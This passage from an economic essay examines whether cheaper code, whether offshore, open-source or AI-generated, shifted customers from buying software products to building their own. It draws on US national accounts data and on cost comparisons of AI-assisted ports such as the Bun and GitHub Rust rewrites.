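If these practices became common, they would have made it cheaper to enter the software business, but they would not have given any one start-up an advantage over its competitors, which had the same investors and could hire in the same cities.

### Indian firms that sold their own products

Several Indian firms went further and competed with the leading vendors under their own names.

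| Firm | Main products | Revenue |
|---|---|---|
| i-flex, now Oracle Financial Services Software | Banking systems | About $870 million, year to March 2026 |
| Infosys, Finacle only | Banking systems | Perhaps $200–300 million a year around 2010 |
| Zoho | Sales, office and accounting software | About $1.1 billion, year to March 2023 |
| Freshworks | Customer support software | $720 million in 2024 |

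For comparison, Salesforce had revenue of $41.5 billion in its last financial year.

The most successful early product was Flexcube, a core banking system, which is the program a bank uses to keep its customers' accounts and balances. It came from CITIL, a software company that Citicorp spun off in India in 1992 with an investment of $400,000. According to the case study *Winds of Change at Oracle Financial* (2011), other banks hesitated to share confidential information with a firm whose name reminded them of a competitor, so CITIL renamed itself i-flex after its main product.

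By 2007 i-flex had sold its core banking system, Flexcube, to more than 300 banks in 120 countries. Knowledge@Wharton (2007) reported that a British research company had rated it the best-selling system of its kind for five years in a row. Flexcube therefore beat the established vendors' products in new sales, though many of the world's largest banks kept the systems they already had. i-flex was weaker in the United States, where Dataquest reported that regulations had for a time prevented it from serving anyone but Citigroup.

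Selling software remained expensive even for a company paying Indian wages. In the early 2000s half the customers for i-flex's Flexcube came through distributors and partners, according to Dataquest's *Rank 30*, and about 40% of i-flex's revenue came from services. The company had added services in 1995 because product sales fluctuated too much.

Oracle then bought i-flex. Network Computing's *Oracle Spends $900M for i-flex Stake* (2005) put the price of Citigroup's 41% stake at $593 million, nearly 1,500 times Citicorp's original investment. Oracle Financial Services Software (2026) reported revenue of 76.7 billion rupees and an operating margin of 44%, well above SAP's. Low wages may explain part of the difference, but Oracle's sales staff also sell the company's products, so Oracle's accounts probably include some of the selling costs.

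In dollars, i-flex's revenue is about 1.7 times its annual rate at the end of 2006. SAP's revenue in euros roughly quadrupled over the same period, helped by several acquisitions. The comparison is rough because Oracle's ownership of i-flex affects how much revenue i-flex records, but it gives no sign that the vendor with cheaper engineers was catching up.

Infosys sold Finacle, its core banking software, to many banks in India, including ICICI Bank, and to others in Africa, the Middle East and the rest of Asia. In the United States, most smaller banks kept renting their core systems from Fiserv, Jack Henry and FIS. Around 2010, products brought in only about 5% of Infosys's revenue, so Finacle was a small business for the company compared with contract programming.

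Zoho and Freshworks, both founded in or near Chennai, sold mainly to smaller companies. In 2025 Zoho's enterprise plan for sales software was listed at $40 per user per month, against $175 for the Salesforce plan of the same name. That 77% difference is far more than any saving on code could explain. Zoho also has a much smaller sales force than Salesforce, and it offers fewer features and a smaller choice of outside consultants and add-on programs. It has no outside shareholders, and in the year to March 2023 its profit was about a third of its revenue.

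Freshworks also had cheap engineers, but it spent more than half of its revenue on sales and marketing in 2023 and made a loss. It entered the market in 2010 with a cheaper alternative to Zendesk, a customer support system popular with small companies. Zendesk kept growing too, with revenue of $1.3 billion in 2021.

The older vendors' growth is the main reason to doubt that these firms displaced them. Salesforce's revenue in the year to January 2026 was about 25 times what it had been in the year Freshworks started, though it bought many companies in between. A shop with 20 employees that chose Zoho might otherwise have used a spreadsheet, so Zoho could win thousands of such customers without taking any revenue from Salesforce. Salesforce's accounts can't show whether it would have grown faster or charged more without these competitors.

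Arun Maheshwari, who ran CSC's Indian business, offered another explanation in Business Today in 2003. He doubted India would become a power in software products because it lacked knowledge of the industries that used them, and he recommended buying foreign firms that had this knowledge. The history of i-flex is consistent with this, since the company started with people who had written software for a bank.

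### Software with a price of zero

Volunteers and companies write open-source software together, and anyone may use, copy and change it for free. It costs customers even less than offshore or generated code, so it is a good test of how much product firms depend on the price of code. In the illustrative example, a rival that gets its whole program for free saves the full $20 development cost and can charge $80.

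Sun Microsystems is the clearest example of a firm that suffered. It sold expensive servers with its own version of the Unix operating system. In the 2000s many customers moved to cheap servers with Intel chips and Linux, a free system that worked much like Unix. Sun's revenue fell from $18.3 billion in its 2001 financial year to $11.4 billion in 2009, and Oracle bought it for $7.4 billion. The dot-com crash, which removed many of Sun's customers, and much faster Intel chips also contributed to the decline. But without Linux, customers leaving Sun would have had to pay for another Unix or switch to Windows.

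Free code did less damage to firms whose customers used the software directly. In 2000, Sun released the code of an office suite that became OpenOffice, a free download. Microsoft kept charging for Office and continued to dominate the market. The city of Munich, which tried harder than most to leave Microsoft, moved about 15,000 computers to Linux and free office programs over roughly ten years, but its council voted in 2017 to go back to Windows. Politics influenced that decision, but staff had also complained about exchanging documents with people who used Microsoft's programs. SugarCRM began offering open-source sales software in 2004, when Salesforce was still small, and Salesforce grew anyway.

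A server's operating system has a few expert users who care about cost and can fix problems themselves, while an office suite has thousands of users who know the old menus and have years of files in the old format. Even if a new office suite is free, the savings offset only a small part of the cost of switching.

Companies also built large businesses on free code. Red Hat gave away its version of Linux and charged for tested updates and support. It had revenue of $3.4 billion in the year to February 2019, and IBM bought it that July for $34 billion. Many companies used the same code without paying, but a bank that ran its payments on Linux wanted support staff to call if the system failed.

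Cloud companies found another way to charge for free code. Amazon rents out computers that run Linux and databases such as MySQL, and handles the installation, backups and repairs. This hurt some of the firms that wrote the code, including the database company MongoDB and the search software company Elastic. Both had given their programs away and earned money by running them for customers, which Amazon did better. MongoDB changed its licence in 2018 to stop cloud providers from selling its database as a service without publishing their own code, and Elastic took a similar step in 2021.

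### Platform changes, bundles and takeovers

Product firms often lost their markets, but usually to other product firms. VisiCalc, the first electronic spreadsheet, came out for the Apple II in 1979. In 1983 Lotus released 1-2-3, which made better use of the new IBM PC, and within two years Lotus had bought VisiCalc's developer. Lotus was later slow to produce a good Windows version, and Microsoft's Excel replaced 1-2-3. None of these changes depended on cheaper programmers. Each new kind of computer forced customers to consider new software anyway, so the expense and effort of switching protected the old vendor less than usual.

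The move to SaaS was a similar change. Siebel was the leading seller of sales software when customers still installed it on their own machines. Its revenue fell from about $2 billion in 2001 to $1.3 billion in 2004, and Oracle agreed to buy it in 2005. Salesforce had revenue of only $176 million in the year to January 2005, so it can't have taken most of what Siebel lost. The rest of the decline probably reflected the slump in technology spending after the dot-com crash.

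Bundling hurt vendors who sold a single program. Suppose a word processor and a spreadsheet cost $300 each, and Microsoft sells both together for $450. A customer who wants Excel pays only $150 more for Word. WordPerfect would have to halve its price to compete, even if its program were just as good. Standalone copies made up more than half of Microsoft's Word sales in 1993 but less than 10% by 2001, according to economists in the National Research Council's *Software, Growth, and the Future of the U.S. Economy* (2006).

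The same research includes rare evidence of what happened when software vendors cut prices sharply, as the sellers of the WordPerfect and Lotus suites did from about 1997. Microsoft's prices had been falling by 7.8% a year until then, but fell by only 0.6% a year between 1997 and 2001. Microsoft seems to have felt little need to respond, presumably because most customers had already settled on Office. Microsoft funded most of the research and supplied the figures on its own prices during a lawsuit, though this finding does not make the company look good.

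Novell bought WordPerfect in 1994 and sold it to Corel less than two years later for a fraction of the price. IBM bought Lotus in 1995 for $3.5 billion. Some takeovers rescue a struggling firm, as with WordPerfect, and others reward a successful one, as with i-flex. A list of firms that no longer exist includes both kinds. Takeovers are also very common, and a group of 1,456 software firms made 3,171 acquisitions between 1970 and 2006.

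### The firms that left no accounts

Salesforce and SAP publish detailed accounts because they survived. Studying only surviving firms makes product firms look safer than they are, an error known as survivorship bias. Avoiding it requires data that follow a group of firms from the start, including those that failed.

*Why Do Software Firms Fail?*, by the management researchers Shanling Li, Jennifer Shang and Sandra Slaughter, studied 870 software companies between 1995 and 2007. Pitt Chronicle's *What Factors Contribute to the Success or Failure of Software Firms?* gives the industry's bankruptcy rate as 15.9%, compared with 4.7% in pharmaceuticals, and O'Reilly's *Structure and Competitive Dynamics of the Software Industry* gives 11% for computer hardware. If 15.9% of the 870 companies failed, about 138 did. The data contain 5,827 yearly observations, so the average failure rate would be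 roughly 2.4% a year.

The researchers then asked which companies lasted. For each company and year, they estimated how much it got out of its spending on development, marketing and operations, compared with the best of its peers. They used these three scores in a model of the failure rate, which in simplified form is

*failure rate = usual rate at that age × exp(−a × development − b × marketing − c × operations)*

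A larger coefficient means being good at an activity protects a company more. Operations had the largest coefficient, although the researchers had expected development and marketing to matter most. Makers of games and graphics software had the highest marketing scores and market values, but failed more often than expected.

This is some evidence that cheap code wouldn't have saved many of the firms that failed, since it helps mainly with development. But the scores come from accounting data, and a company in trouble may look inefficient because its sales have already collapsed. The data also stop in 2007, before Zoho and Freshworks became serious competitors, and they don't show how many firms lost their customers to a cheaper product.

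The same bias affects the record of low-cost challengers. Dataquest called successful product companies rare in India, and venture investors in the early 2000s told Tech Monitor that Indian programmers had less experience with packaged software than with other work. Zoho and Freshworks are well known because they grew. Comparing their revenue with Salesforce's leaves out the Indian start-ups that failed, so the odds for a challenger with cheap engineers were probably worse than these four firms suggest.

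## Whether customers went back to writing their own software

Figures on customer spending avoid survivorship bias because they include payments to vendors that later failed. The US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), which compiles the national accounts, estimates how much American businesses invest each year in software products, in programs that contractors write to order, and in programs written in-house. If cheap code makes building more attractive than buying, spending should move from products to the other two categories.

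### Software spending from 1985 to 2024

The amounts below come from BEA's *Private Fixed Investment in Intellectual Property Products*, with each source's share of the total in brackets.

| | 1985 | 2000 | 2010 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-house | $11.2 billion (47%) | $36.4 billion (23%) | $45.8 billion (20%) | $97.4 billion (14%) |
| Contract | $7.7 billion (32%) | $63.9 billion (41%) | $100.4 billion (44%) | $261.0 billion (38%) |
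| Products | $4.9 billion (21%) | $56.5 billion (36%) | $80.3 billion (35%) | $334.6 billion (48%) |

Contrary to the prediction, customers moved away from writing their own software over the whole period. The share of products more than doubled, while the share of in-house work fell by more than two-thirds. Most of that fall came early, during the years of fourth-generation languages and CASE tools, and the in-house share was down to 19% by 1998. General Motors returned to in-house work in 2012, but too few companies followed to reverse the trend, and the in-house share fell from 18% that year to 14% in 2024.

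Companies kept writing their own software. In-house spending grew almost ninefold in 39 years, while the US economy grew a little less than sevenfold in dollars. But spending on software products and contractors grew much faster.

The prediction fits the data better between 2005 and 2010. Products' share fell from 42% to 35%, while contractors' share rose from 37% to 44%. Indian contractors were growing quickly in those years, so some customers may well have hired cheap programmers instead of buying a product. But in-house teams gained no share, and much of the products' loss came in a single year. According to BEA, product spending fell by nearly 10% in 2010 and rose by 14% in 2011. By 2018 products had regained their 2005 share.

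By 2024, AI assistants had not visibly shifted customers toward writing their own software. Spending on in-house software rose by 27% between 2021 and 2024, while spending on software products rose by 37%. These figures don't cover build-or-buy decisions made since 2025.

### How BEA measures each kind

Nobody sends an invoice for in-house software, so BEA estimates it from programmers' pay. BEA's *Private Fixed Investment* (2019) describes a calculation that comes to roughly

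*in-house spending = ½ × programmers and analysts × average wage + benefits + other costs*

BEA uses half because it assumes that these employees spend about half their time on new or significantly improved software. It doesn't count the rest of their time, which includes routine maintenance. This is one reason the series has only $20 billion for 1993, whereas Glynn put internal development at $150 billion or more.

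Moylan's *Estimation of Software in the U.S. National Accounts* traces that assumption to a study of 487 organisations from around 1980, whose best estimate was that programmers spent 62% of their time on new software. BEA chose 50% partly to show that the number was approximate. If programmers' use of their time has changed, the assumption could distort the trend, but probably not enough to reverse it. For example, if they actually spent 40% of their time on new software in 1985 and 62% in 2024, the in-house share would still have fallen from 42% to 17%.

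In-house spending also jumped by 56% between 1998 and 1999. Companies are unlikely to have hired that many programmers in a year. A change in the employment data is a more plausible cause. If the earlier figures are too low, the true fall since 1985 was larger than the table shows.

A change in the definition of in-house software matters more. Until 2018 the in-house series included programs that software firms wrote in order to sell copies. In *Preview of the 2018 Comprehensive Update*, Chute, McCulla and Smith (2018) announced that BEA would move this work to research and development, in figures from 1987 onward. In-house work rose from 30% of software spending in 1998 to 38% in 2010 under the old definition (BEA 2017), but only from 19% to 20% under the new one. The new definition suits our question better, because the old figures counted work such as Microsoft's on Windows and could make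 it look as if customers were going back to writing their own software.

For contract work and products, BEA starts with the sellers' receipts, adds imports, and subtracts exports and purchases by households and governments. Around 2001, according to Moylan, the trade figures covered only software that crossed the border as goods, and put 1999 software imports at $0.5 billion. They missed software sent over data links, as most code from Bangalore was. BEA planned to widen the definition in its next big revision, but the early figures may miss some offshore contract work and so understate the move to cheap contractors.

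The in-house series leaves out engineers at captive centres, such as an American bank's office in Hyderabad, because they aren't on a US payroll, even though they write software for their own employer. If such centres wrote $30 billion of new software for American companies in 2024, and none of it appears elsewhere in the accounts, counting it would raise the in-house share from 14% to about 18%.

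### Subscriptions

The move to SaaS could have caused a break in the product series, because renting a program doesn't obviously count as investment. According to the Advisory Expert Group on National Accounts' *Measuring Cloud Computing in Macroeconomic Statistics* (2021), BEA avoided this by treating subscriptions like packaged software, even when the program runs on the vendor's computers. BEA leaves out software that customers pay for by usage, so products' true share is somewhat higher than the table shows.

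However, a software subscription also covers hosting and support, much of which customers used to pay for separately when they installed programs on their own machines. SAP spends 18% of its revenue on running its software and supporting customers. If we take 18% off all product spending in 2024, products' share falls from 48% to 43%, still about twice its 1985 level.

### Prices and quantities

Spending alone can't show how much software companies wrote. BEA adds up what in-house programmers cost, so if a team finds a way to write the same programs with half the people, its recorded spending halves. Cheap code could therefore shrink the in-house share while companies built as much as ever. To allow for this, we can divide the growth in spending by the change in price:

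*growth in quantity = growth in spending ÷ growth in price*

The prices below are from BEA's *Price Index for Private Fixed Investment in Intellectual Property Products*.

| 1985 to 2024 | Spending | Price | Quantity |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-house | 8.7 times | Down 19% | 11 times |
| Contract | 34 times | Down 19% | 42 times |
| Products | 68 times | Down 88% | About 570 times |

BEA adjusts product prices for quality, so the index falls if a new version of a spreadsheet does more than the old one at the same price. By this measure, products became about 85% cheaper relative to in-house software. Cheaper code makes building software more attractive only if vendors' prices fall by less, and over these four decades they fell by far more. Vendors could cut prices partly because the growth in the number of computers gave each of them many more buyers to share the cost of development.

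The quantities are rough because every purchase of a product is counted, while a program that a company writes for itself is counted once, however many employees use it. The in-house index is also weak. Before 1997 it made no direct allowance for programmers becoming more productive, so it largely leaves out any gains from CASE tools and fourth-generation languages. But for in-house software to have grown as fast as products, in-house programmers' productivity would have had to rise about 50 times more than BEA allowed for, which is implausible.

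The indexes can't show whether contractors became cheaper than in-house teams. BEA's prices for the two are nearly identical in every year because it uses the contract index for both. That index draws on American programmers' wages, so it wouldn't directly change if a customer saved 30% by moving a contract from Dallas to Chennai.

Price can't fully explain the shift to products, because their share of spending kept rising after they had stopped getting cheaper relative to in-house software. From 2017 to 2024, that share rose from 41% to 48%, even though the price of products fell less (9%) than the price of in-house software (11%).

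The price of building software may have fallen faster than official figures show. Fleming (2023), in *Enterprise Information and Communications Technology*, estimated that the price of in-house and contract software fell by 7.6% a year between 2015 and 2020, 6.5 percentage points faster than in the official figures. At that rate, building became a third cheaper in five years, while the official price of products fell by only 10%. The in-house share of spending still dropped from 19% to 16%. Fleming, a former chief economist of IBM whose work BEA funded, had no direct data on in-house teams' productivity and used software firms' productivity as a substitute. If in-house teams improved more slowly, the estimate overstates the price fall.

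Customers presumably had reasons besides price for buying software rather than writing it. Fleming cites a finding that SaaS can meet as much as 90% of a business function's needs. A sales manager who can get 90% of what she wants this month may not want to wait a year for the rest, even if the in-house version would cost less.

### Packaged business systems in the 1990s

The clearest case of products replacing in-house programs is the spread of packaged business systems such as SAP's R/3, released in 1992. A manufacturer at the time might have had separate COBOL programs for orders, stock and accounts, written by its own staff over 20 years. Each program kept its own customer file, so when a customer moved, clerks had to change the address in three places. Orders reached the accounts only when a nightly job copied them across.

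R/3 kept everything in one database. When a clerk entered an order, the system checked the stock and reserved the goods, and when the goods left the warehouse it updated the accounts. A company adapted the system mostly by filling in tables of tax rates, warehouses and approval limits. If the tables didn't cover something, the company's programmers could write additions in SAP's own language, but every addition made the next upgrade harder. Many companies changed their procedures to suit the software, as Brooks had seen small firms do with payroll packages.

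SAP and its rivals benefited because companies were already moving from mainframes to client/server systems, which meant rewriting or replacing their old programs, and had to repair any they kept to handle dates from 2000 onward. If repairs would cost $5 million and a packaged system $20 million, the package would cost only $15 million more than keeping the old programs. SAP's revenue grew roughly tenfold between 1992 and 1998.

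The national accounts fit this story. According to BEA, in-house software spending was $17.9 billion in 1990 and $17.4 billion in 1996, while spending on software products doubled to $26.4 billion. The flat in-house figure is better evidence of replacement than the growth in product spending, which also includes Windows and word processors that no customer would have written. The accounts don't show what happened to the programmers, some of whom probably spent the decade connecting the new system to the old programs that remained.

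Packaged systems could be expensive and risky to install. The chocolate maker Hershey spent about $112 million on software from SAP and two other vendors, and in 1999 it couldn't deliver many of its Halloween orders because of problems with the new system. Much of the money spent on such projects went to contractors who set up the software and trained the staff.

Growth in contract spending is ambiguous evidence that customers went back to building their own software. By BEA's figures, contract spending more than doubled between 1990 and 1996, from $14.2 billion to $30.7 billion, while packaged systems were spreading. Moylan notes that contract software often combines new code with existing programs, including packaged ones. When a company pays Accenture to adapt SAP's software, part of the bill may count as contract programming even though the company has bought a product. Some of the contractors'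 38% share in 2024 therefore reflects demand for products.

### Large companies and proprietary software

By contrast, James Bessen, an economist at Boston University, argued that big companies outside the software industry invested heavily in their own programs and used them to increase their lead over smaller rivals. Bessen (2021), in *Unlocking Frontier Technology*, put spending on such programs at $234 billion in 2019, nearly as much as companies invested in industrial equipment other than IT. He also calculated that only about 4% of software developers worked in the industries of the big technology companies, such as software publishing and web search.

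The Becker's Hospital Review article *innovation faces huge obstacles from big tech* quotes Bessen as writing that the four largest companies in each industry had increased investment in their own software eightfold since 2000, far more than the next-largest companies. In the national accounts, in-house and contract software spending together grew only about two and a half times between 2000 and 2019.

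It is hard to tell whether software made these companies bigger or whether big companies could afford more software. Bessen (2020), in *Industry Concentration and Information Technology*, tried to separate these explanations with instrumental variables, the method Tambe and Hitt used to check their results on captive centres. He needed a factor that led some industries to use more proprietary software but should not otherwise have affected the largest firms' market share. He found a strong link between proprietary software and industry concentration, large enough to account for most of the rise in concentration, with the top four firms gaining most. The result depends on the assumption that the factor had no other effect on concentration, which nobody can fully test.

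Brynjolfsson, Jin and Wang, in *Information Technology, Firm Size, and Industrial Concentration*, reached a similar conclusion with Census Bureau data on individual firms. Companies that used more IT grew larger, and their sales grew more than their employment. The study covers IT in general, so some of the effect may come from products that any competitor could buy.

### Why bigger companies build more

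A company can use one program in all its branches at once, whereas each warehouse needs its own forklift truck. If a retailer spends $2 million on stock-management software, the cost is $200,000 per shop for a chain of ten and $2,000 per shop for a chain of a thousand.

In *The Adoption of Non-Rival Inputs and Firm Scope*, Jiang and Rubinton (2024) studied companies' spending on in-house and contract software, counted together, using a Census Bureau investment survey from 2002 to 2018. They measured a firm's scope by its number of establishments, such as shops or factories. Firms with more establishments were more likely to invest in such software. But among firms that invested, those with more establishments spent a smaller share of their capital budget on it, as we would expect if one program can serve all of a firm's establishments.

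The survey includes only software that companies record as an asset, and companies used to record very little. Moylan reported that the 1998 survey found $11.7 billion of software, while BEA counted $92.2 billion, partly because the survey's instructions excluded much of it. Jiang and Rubinton point out that accounting rules require companies to record software they develop for internal use, and they separately examined listed companies, which must follow them.

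They also built a model to estimate the effects of cheaper proprietary software. They fitted it to 2018 data, then raised the cost of such software to its late-1980s level and compared the results. At the 2018 cost, the share of firms with their own software was more than three times as high, and those firms had grown while the others had shrunk. The fall in cost explained about 20% of the increase in the share of sales going to the top 1% of firms. This is much less than Bessen's "most", but Jiang and Rubinton measured only the effect of cheaper software, and companies may have invested more for other reasons too.

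In the model, cheaper code led more companies to build their own software, as predicted. The model doesn't test whether companies would build software instead of buying packages, because its firms can only have their own software or go without.

The effect on small companies depends on whether they also start building their own software. In a version of the model where every firm already had its own software, a lower price reduced concentration. If coding agents made custom programs affordable for a chain of ten shops, the largest retailers could lose some of the advantage Bessen described.

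### Common functions and distinctive ones

Bessen's evidence is consistent with the fall in the in-house share. Becker's Hospital Review reports his figures as growth in "internal software" from $19 billion in 1985 to more than $240 billion. The 1985 figure matches the sum of BEA's in-house and contract spending. By 2024 that sum had reached $358 billion, but its share of all software spending had dropped from 79% to 52%. Companies had far more software of their own, but their spending on products had grown even faster. Contractors received more than 70% of the $358 billion, so outsiders often wrote this "internal" software.

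The most likely explanation is that companies bought software for tasks they did the same way as everyone else and built it for tasks that set them apart. Walmart wrote most of its own systems for decades. One of them, Retail Link, let suppliers see how their goods were selling in each shop, which helped Walmart keep its shelves full with less stock. But in 2007 Walmart chose SAP's software for its accounts, where a better system was unlikely to win shoppers from a competitor.

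In the 1990s Compaq, then a leading maker of personal computers, made the same distinction within a single project. It installed a packaged business system but wrote its own programs for forecasting and order management, because it was starting to build computers to order and didn't want to handle orders exactly as its rivals did.

These cases fit what the Australian IT managers told Hung and Low about strategy and competitive advantage, but the national accounts can't confirm the explanation. The accounts classify software by who wrote it rather than what it does, so they don't show how much of the $97 billion of in-house work in 2024 went to distinctive systems and how much went to payroll programs that hadn't yet been replaced.

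Shares of spending also understate how much programming customers still do, because a product's price covers sales staff, hosting and profit, whereas the in-house figure is an estimate of production costs. Salesforce spends 14% of its revenue on research and development, and SAP spends 18%. If those shares are typical, roughly $47 billion to $60 billion of the $335 billion that American businesses spent on software products in 2024 went to development. The same businesses spent considerably more than that on new software written by their own staff.

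## How AI-generated code differs from outsourced code

The national accounts data on software end in 2024, before coding agents were common. An agent resembles a contractor in that the customer describes a job and gets back a program. A blog post called *The GPU Is the New Bangalore* advises people who use agents to do what successful offshoring customers did: write detailed specifications, divide the work into parts they can check, and read the code that comes back.

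The table compares AI and outsourcing as ways to get code without writing it. AI companies charge by the token, a piece of a word that the model reads or writes.

| Property | Outsourced code | Code from an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Price | An hourly rate or a fixed price | A charge per token, or a subscription |
| Speed | Weeks or months, and often a day's wait for an answer | Minutes to weeks |
| Specification | Detailed, and mostly complete before work starts | Still necessary, but cheap to revise after seeing a working version |
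| Who understands the result | The contractor's programmers, until they leave | Perhaps nobody, though an agent can explain the code |
| Who answers for faults | The contractor, as far as the contract goes | The customer |
| Upkeep | The contractor or the customer's staff | Agents, with the customer's staff checking them |
| Who can order the work | Companies large enough to manage a contract | Anyone who can describe what they want |

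### Two large ports

In May 2026, AI agents translated Bun, a program for running JavaScript code, from the programming language Zig into Rust. One engineer, Jarred Sumner, supervised the port of 535,496 lines of Zig, which took 11 days. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) explains that many of Bun's bugs came from mistakes in managing memory, which Rust's compiler can often catch before the program runs.

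He first spent about three hours discussing with Claude, Anthropic's model, how each Zig pattern should look in Rust, and saved the conclusions as a guide. After a trial on three files, he had up to 64 copies of Claude working on the other files at once. For each file, one copy wrote the Rust version, two others looked for mistakes without seeing the first one's reasoning, and a fourth made the corrections. The copies soon began to undo one another's work, so he changed their instructions. According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, the writing took about two days, after which nothing compiled, and the copies needed about 12 more hours to fix the compiler errors.

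The agents then worked through Bun's tests, which make more than a million checks. Bun's developers had written the tests in a third language, TypeScript, so the same tests worked on both versions. Within two days of the first full run, the number of failing test files fell from 972 to 23. After the new version passed every test and Sumner merged it, his team had to fix 19 things that had stopped working.

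GitHub's port was larger and slower, taking the software that runs its Copilot agent from TypeScript to more than 800,000 lines of Rust in about 14.5 weeks. *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration* (Jovanović, 2026) reports that coding agents wrote most of the code under the direction of Stephen Toub, while his teammates built connections to other software and reviewed the work. The team replaced the old program piece by piece, in 128 sets of changes, and ran the existing tests on the new code throughout. They released 135 versions during the port, so customers didn't have to wait for it to finish.

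Expert engineers led both projects. Sumner wrote the first version of Bun, and Toub is a Distinguished Engineer at Microsoft. The developer Willison (2026) called the Bun port "an extremely sophisticated piece of agentic engineering". Both men also work for companies that sell the agents they used. Anthropic bought Bun in 2025, and Microsoft owns GitHub.

Neither port seems to have displaced anyone. Sumner thought three engineers would have needed about a year to do the work by hand. He said his team would never have done that, and he would have kept fixing the bugs one at a time. Downie (2026), in *Making the migration affordable*, quotes Toub's similar conclusion about GitHub's port, that agents "made an entire category of project feasible".

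### What an agent's code costs

The formula for the effective cost of offshore work also applies to agents if we replace the contractor's bill with the charge for AI. For Bun's port, that charge was about $165,000 at Anthropic's list prices. If three engineers each work 2,000 hours a year, the port replaced 6,000 hours of work, and the AI cost $27.50 per hour replaced. Sumner's time adds $2.20 per hour replaced, assuming he worked 12 hours a day and cost $100 an hour.

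*The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) reports that GitHub's port cost about $120,000 in AI use and took roughly three weeks of Toub's time. Toub estimated that without agents, a whole team would have needed a year or two; the table assumes five people for one year.

| Per hour of in-house work | Offshore example | Bun port | GitHub port |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-house cost | $100 | $100 | $100 |
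| Contractor or AI | $54.60 | $27.50 | $12.00 |
| The customer's own people | $15.00 | $2.20 | $1.20, plus teammates' time |
| Effective cost | $69.60 | $29.70 | At least $13.20 |
| Saving | 30% | 70% | At most 87% |

These savings depend on the two engineers' guesses about work that nobody did by hand, but the guesses would have to be badly wrong for offshoring to be cheaper. If Bun had needed only half as many hours as guessed, its effective cost would still have been about $59.

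In both ports, the AI cost far more than the lead engineer's time, mainly because tests and other agents did most of the checking. According to Jovanović, no human read all 800,000 lines of GitHub's new code. At 300 lines an hour, one careful reading would have taken nearly 2,700 hours and cost about $267,000, more than twice as much as the AI.

Most software jobs suit agents less well than the Bun port did. A new program might take 100 hours in-house, or $10,000 at $100 an hour. Engineers would spend 30 of those hours writing code and the other 70 deciding what to build, designing it and testing it. At the Bun port's rate, an agent would write the code for $825, but an engineer would spend 10 extra hours reading and correcting it. The total would be $8,825 ($825 for the agent, $7,000 for the 70 hours of other work and $1,000 for the extra 10 hours), a saving of only 12%.

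People account for 91% of the cost of AI-assisted development, so most of the cost now goes to specification, testing and review. Even if the AI were free, the saving would rise only to 20%. Brooks described this limit in 1986, and it also explains why DNV GL Software gained nothing when it tried to offshore coding alone.

Prices are still falling, at least for a given benchmark score. In September, Cognition, which sells a coding agent called Devin, announced a model that came within one point of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 on a coding benchmark and cost 64% less to run (*Introducing SWE-2*, 2026).

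### Specifications and speed

The two ports, like the year-2000 repairs that established India's contractors, started with a program that already did what the customer wanted. Engineer's Codex makes the same point about rewrites in general, and adds that agents tend to miss an old system's hidden behaviour. New software is harder because there is no old version to check it against, and because people often learn what they want by trying things out.

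Agents can also write large programs from scratch. OpenAI described a project in which three engineers started with no human-written code and had about a million lines five months later, after merging roughly 1,500 sets of changes. The engineers would have worked about 2,500 hours between them. Reading a million lines at 300 an hour takes over 3,300 hours, so they can't have read everything closely even if they had done nothing else. They were also building software for their own company and could decide what it should do.

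An incomplete specification causes less delay when the code comes back quickly. Radio Shack had to wait overnight to find out whether its contractor in India had understood. Someone who gives an AI agent a small job can see the result in minutes and correct the request. *The GPU Is the New Bangalore* recommends specifying work in detail, as in offshoring, but for a small program it may now be easier to give a loose description, look at the result and try again. This works less well for a payroll system, where a mistake may not show until the end of the tax year.

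### FrontierCode 2.0

A code change can pass its tests and still not be good enough to keep. *FrontierCode*, a benchmark from Cognition, also measures whether the people responsible for a program would accept an agent's changes to it. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes the first version, for which more than 20 maintainers of open-source projects wrote tasks based on their own code, spending over 40 hours on each. The maintainers also set the standard for an acceptable change, including its tests, its style and whether it altered anything it shouldn't have.

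The second version of the FrontierCode benchmark has larger tasks and higher standards, according to Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026). A change scores zero if it fails any condition that a maintainer would insist on. Otherwise its score depends on how well it meets the remaining criteria. The best result so far is the 49.1% that Anthropic reported for Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026).

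That figure is an average score, and an acceptable change can score less than 100%, so at least 49.1% of the model's changes, and probably more, met every essential condition. If those changes scored 85% on average, the share would be 58%. At worst, an engineer with tasks this hard would have to read about two changes for every one she could accept, unless her comments on the first helped the agent with the second.

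The published results cover only AI models, so we can't say whether a contractor would do better. Outsourced work also has flaws, and the German financial company often got lower quality from offshore teams than it expected.

The benchmark also shows that cheap models may end up costing more on difficult work. Cognition's own SWE-2 scored 50% on an earlier version, close to Claude Opus 5.5's 54.6%. On the new version, SWE-2 scored 23.9% and Opus 5.5 scored 45.5%.

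### Whether anyone understands the code

A contractor's programmer who wrote a billing system knew how it worked and could usually explain why it worked that way. If an AI agent writes the system and nobody reads the code closely, there may be nobody who can do that. Danjou has overseen more than forty merged changes in a port to Rust, a language he can't write. *Brownfield Agentic Engineering* (Osmani, 2026) reports that some engineers see an agent's code as like code inherited from another team from the moment it arrives. Osmani warns that unsupervised agents in an old codebase can produce working code with the wrong design and tests that break easily.

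A counterargument is that AI agents can read and explain the code themselves. *Rewriting Scientific Software with Agents* (Turner, 2026) describes an add-on for Anthropic's Claude Code that lists the rules an old program follows, with references to the relevant lines of code. After a person approves the plan, the add-on writes a new version and runs both versions on the same inputs to compare the results. It also puts deliberate mistakes into the new code to check that the tests catch them. Turner thinks the add-on could be useful for scientific programs whose authors have left the university.

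The contractors who learned a customer's system often didn't stay. Turnover at Indian vendors was high, and customers had to pay for teaching the replacements. An AI agent can study the same program again whenever somebody asks, for the price of the tokens. A customer that has the code can also switch to another company's agent, so it depends much less on the first agent's supplier than it would on a contractor employing the only people who knew the system.

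But agents can't find knowledge that exists only in people's heads. At the German company, that included much of the knowledge about one old payment system. An agent can discover that a bank's program charges no fee on certain accounts, but it can't tell from the code alone whether the law requires this, a manager once promised it to a customer, or a programmer made a mistake. A company can reduce the problem by keeping the instructions it gives agents and the reasons for them, but it would have to do this as the work goes along.

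### Who answers for faults

A contractor on a fixed price had to correct its mistakes at its own expense before the customer accepted the program. An AI company charges for its tokens whether or not the code is good, and the customer pays again to have the agent fix it. The Bun team had to deal with its 19 regressions itself.

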